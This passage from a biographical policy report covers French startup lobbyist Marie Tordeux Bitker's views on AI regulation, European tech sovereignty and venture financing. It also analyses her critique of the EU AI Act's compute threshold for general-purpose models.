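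Her other quoted remark is closer to her work at France Digitale. She said that France and Europe could still have companies in the AI value chain, which runs from chips to finished applications. Such companies "must exist" to keep creating jobs and to respect fundamental rights and European values. By defending European industry partly as a way to protect people's rights, she linked her employer's interests to the council's.

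The same page quotes her on rights and economics, and Meyer on the environment and work. They might have divided the drafting this way, or only the interviews. On 24 January 2025 she represented the council without him at an event on AI and industrial relations in Rome, held at Italy's National Council for Economics and Labour, the CESE's Italian counterpart. She presented the opinion and covered all four conditions. According to CESE's *Présentation de l'avis* (2025), she stressed decent working conditions and warned that AI could further marginalise women, recent graduates and employees in vulnerable sectors such as financial services and insurance.

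### Effect on the summit and on policy

The opinion attracted attention, but any effect on the Paris summit or French policy is hard to establish. Meyer's group listed coverage in *Le Monde*, *La Tribune* and four other outlets, and the council planned a public event with the National Digital Council on citizens' role in AI, three days before the summit. Meyer was pessimistic, saying that the AI race had begun without anyone questioning its purpose.

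EU law has since moved partly in the opposite direction. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed duties including transparency requirements of the kind the council had wanted to strengthen.

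## Her own statements on regulation and European technology

Tordeux Bitker gave her fullest known account of her own views in *Regulation vs. Attractivity*, a 45-minute Dailymotion panel discussion in June 2025. She appeared as France Digitale's director of public affairs and often said "we" to mean the association, so her opinions and her employer's overlap. But she was answering live questions, and several times she identified a view as her own.

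The panel probably took place on 13 June 2025 and, less certainly, at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. The moderator said that President Emmanuel Macron had appeared at the fair "two days ago" with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. Harme (2025) had announced that session in *Macron, tech leaders to debate Europe's AI future at VivaTech*, and Forvis Mazars' *Experience VivaTech 2025* (2025) dates the partnership between Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia to 11 June.

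The other panellists were David Tudor, general counsel of the investment company Prosus, and Michelle Bourgeois of PwC Canada. The automatic transcript does not label speakers, but the moderator's cues and the speakers' references to their employers identify nearly all of Tordeux Bitker's answers.

### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

The moderator began with Europe's dependence on American technology and the fear that the US government could use it as leverage. Tordeux Bitker welcomed Europe's new interest in sovereignty, which she attributed to the war in Ukraine and the Covid crisis. But she said Europe would never be autonomous along the whole supply chain, which Bourgeois described as running from critical minerals to chips, data centres, models and services.

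Tordeux Bitker wanted to treat strategic sectors differently. In defence, and perhaps health, she would ask whether another country could access the data. In other sectors, she would ask how to help European companies lead in their part of the chain.

The moderator raised Mistral's plan to put 18,000 Nvidia chips in new data centres in the name of European sovereignty. Tordeux Bitker thought this acceptable if French companies could use the computing power. A European company would run the service, comply with EU law and not have to obey an executive order from another country. That arrangement protects data better than it protects the supply of chips, because the US government can restrict Nvidia's exports, as it has for China, and so could stop Mistral from expanding or replacing its hardware.

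Tudor preferred to talk about leadership. He thought Europe should make itself a place where technology companies want to grow, and that sovereignty would follow. Tordeux Bitker liked the idea but kept her exception for strategic sectors. The exception was justified, because a thriving startup scene does not by itself prevent a foreign government from obtaining hospital records.

### Why Europe has few technology giants

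Tordeux Bitker disagreed with the moderator's suggestion, common in Brussels, that foreign companies came to dominate because Europe went 20 years without regulating digital markets. She said Europe had lacked money and the will to create champions. Tudor also disagreed with the moderator, but mainly because he thinks governments should let a technology develop before deciding what to regulate.

Her answer is hard to reconcile with her comments ten minutes earlier on the Digital Markets Act, when she argued that competition law helps new search engines and language models enter markets that two or three large companies control. If so, the absence of such a law for two decades presumably hurt earlier entrants. Her two claims are compatible only if regulation matters much less than capital. That seems to be her view, because she called regulation one tool among several, alongside financing,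 talent and public purchasing.

She spoke in most detail about financing. She said Europe has plenty of savings in pension funds and insurance, but little of that money reaches venture capital. She also said data from a European fund showed that investments in European companies are at least as profitable as investments in American ones. She gave no figures or dates, and venture returns vary a lot with the years and funds compared.

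Tordeux Bitker said insurers stay away from venture funds, even if returns are good, because savers can withdraw money from life insurance when they want, whereas a venture fund ties it up for years. She proposed large funds of funds, which spread money across many venture funds, and more ways for investors to get their money out. Spreading the money reduces the risk of heavy losses from one bad fund, but does much less to help an insurer that has to repay many savers at once.

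Bourgeois described a similar problem in Canada, where banks are cautious. She said startups there get early funding at home but nothing on the American scale, so it makes sense for them to go to the United States. Tudor added that Europe's fragmented market slows companies' growth. Tordeux Bitker's answer to fragmentation was the 28th regime, though she called harmonising tax and labour law across the EU unthinkable.

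She was also cautious about a campaign to attract researchers leaving the United States. She called it legitimate, but thought France should first protect its own research funding. She said engineers were returning to France after internships in America, and that the coming budget bills could undo that progress. She also claimed that France's brain drain had stopped, but gave no figures.

### Buying technology instead of building it

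Tordeux Bitker said the French government had not settled whether to make its own technology or buy it. She accepted that the armed forces ministry might build its own, but wanted the rest of the government to employ enough experts to understand the technology and then buy it.

She also wanted the state to buy European. She said that Americans buy American and the Chinese buy Chinese, but nobody seems to buy European. The moderator told Tudor that American companies say European services are worse. He replied that if a technology was strategic, Europe would have to invest in it, even if that cost a little more in the short term than buying American. Tordeux Bitker did not address quality.

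Her preference for the state to buy services rather than build them suits France Digitale's members, since startups cannot sell the state a service it has built for itself. Buying European protects sovereignty only while the supplier stays European. Four months earlier, the merger submission that named her as a contact had defended startups' freedom to sell themselves to the largest platforms, most of which are American. A ministry that chose a French supplier to avoid depending on an American one could still end up doing so if an American platform bought the supplier.

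### A pause in new digital rules

Late in the discussion, the moderator asked whether the EU should regulate design features such as "dark patterns", which trick people into clicking or buying. Tordeux Bitker questioned whether Europe needed more rules, since it already had laws on competition, online content, data and AI, as well as civil and company law. She thought lawmakers could not scrap these and start again, but should stop adding to them, let the market grow and see whether anything was missing.

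The moderator's example partly supports her. The Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, so better enforcement might do more than a new law. Her approach works less well for AI. Most of the AI Act's duties had not yet begun in June 2025, so lawmakers could not yet learn much about gaps in them.

Tudor wanted to go further than she did. He considered the existing rules unfit for purpose and favoured dismantling some of them. Bourgeois worried about regulating features before anyone understood their effects, but also wanted governments to react faster. She gave the example of "likes" on social media, which their designers knew would keep people hooked.

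Tordeux Bitker's call for a pause is also hard to reconcile with parts of the CESE opinion she co-wrote five months earlier. For example, the opinion proposes a right to use public services without digital tools, which would probably need new legislation. She did not say on the panel whether she would make exceptions.

### Her case against the compute threshold

Her most specific criticism of the AI Act was of the computation threshold above which a model faces stricter rules. She compared it to internet access twenty years ago, when a family might have shared one hour. A lawmaker setting a threshold then might have regulated anyone with unlimited access, which arrived just two years later.

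She added that everything changed because many different kinds of people were using the internet, not because use was heavier. She concluded that a rule built on one threshold would not work, and that regulation should be technology-neutral and adaptable.

The threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covers the whole of a model's training. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

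where parameters are the adjustable values inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10^24 operations and fall just below the threshold.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated the cost of training at that level at tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. As Tordeux Bitker argued, the threshold will get easier to reach. If each of the 18,000 chips in Mistral's plan performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a fairly cautious assumption for recent hardware, together they would pass 10^25 operations in about 13 days.

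Her comparison is less apt in terms of who bears the burden. The internet rule she imagined would have applied to ordinary families, while the AI Act's threshold applies to companies that train very large models, not to the people who use them or to most startups that build products on them. Crossing the threshold adds duties but doesn't stop a company from selling its model.

### What the Act already allows

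The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which updates part of a law without sending the whole law back through the legislative process.

But the Act sets no timetable for adjusting the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that there is no automatic formula for doing so, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. In September 2026, more than a year after the panel, *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave 10^25 as the figure in force. So her worry about an outdated number is reasonable, although the cause would be a slow Commission rather than a rigid law.

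A company above the threshold can also contest its classification. Under the Commission's guidelines, it must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk (summarised in Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This gives some protection to a company whose model used a lot of computation without becoming especially capable.

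The Commission can also designate a model below the computation threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, according to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. The last two criteria come close to what Tordeux Bitker said had mattered about the internet, which was who was using it.

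*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power to designate ESM3, a biology model, even though its developers trained it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

Still, the computation threshold probably determines how most models are classified in practice. Crossing it triggers a presumption automatically, whereas designation requires the Commission to examine a particular model and decide. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the presumption "crucial", even though only one of the annex's criteria concerns computation. Tordeux Bitker was right that the threshold matters a lot, although she was wrong to suggest that the Act depends on it alone.

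The Commission's freedom to revise the rules is the best answer to her objection, but rules that change quickly are harder to plan around, as her France Digitale colleague Agata Hidalgo had already complained in 2024. The association could ask for long notice before each change, but it would still have to give up some flexibility or some certainty.

### How well computation tracks risk

Even supporters of using computation to measure danger accept that it is an indirect measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates a way to pause AI development, defends it because regulators can measure computation objectively and intervene early. Pinsent Masons, citing the Act's recitals, explains that developers should know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. By contrast, nobody can count a model's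 users before its release or fully test its abilities before training ends.

Tordeux Bitker's analogy suggests that the threshold will eventually catch ordinary products. Recent research focuses more on the risk that it will miss dangerous ones. *Beyond Training* finds training thresholds useful for initial screening but says they do not cover what happens after training. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, and this extra computation does not count as training.

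Developers can also stay below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one), further training of an existing model, and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries. It adds that regulators have no independent technical means of checking the amounts companies report.

This research supports Tordeux Bitker's doubts about relying on one number, but it does little for her case against new rules, because closing these gaps would require regulators to test models' capabilities, monitor them after release and verify what developers report. She did not say what should replace the threshold. It would be sensible for regulators to use computation to choose which models to examine more closely, then decide how strictly to regulate each one based on evidence about it. The Act already does part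 of this by letting developers contest the presumption.

### Other public appearances

Her other known appearances reveal much less about her views. CESE's notice of her 2023 hearing on the service economy does not include her answers.

In spring 2024 the French group La villa numeris published *Pour une IA à impact positif* (Aufaure, 2024), a report on "positive-impact" AI. The report thanks Tordeux Bitker as one of 20 contributors, who also include the head of the national research agency CNRS and a trade union official. It supports regulation that does not come at the expense of innovation, which is close to France Digitale's position, and dismisses apocalyptic talk about AI as unfounded. It attributes neither view to her, and her contribution does not mean that she agreed with every conclusion.

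CESE's *IA* (2025) lists her as a moderator of a session on making AI more democratic, part of the council's public event on citizens and AI before the Paris summit. Her co-moderator was Jean Cattan, secretary general of the National Digital Council. The speakers included representatives of the consultation platform Make.org, the cities of Paris and Rennes, and a group that monitors public bodies' algorithms. CESE's account does not quote her.

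She has made no known statement of her own about catastrophic risk from AI or about humans losing control of it.
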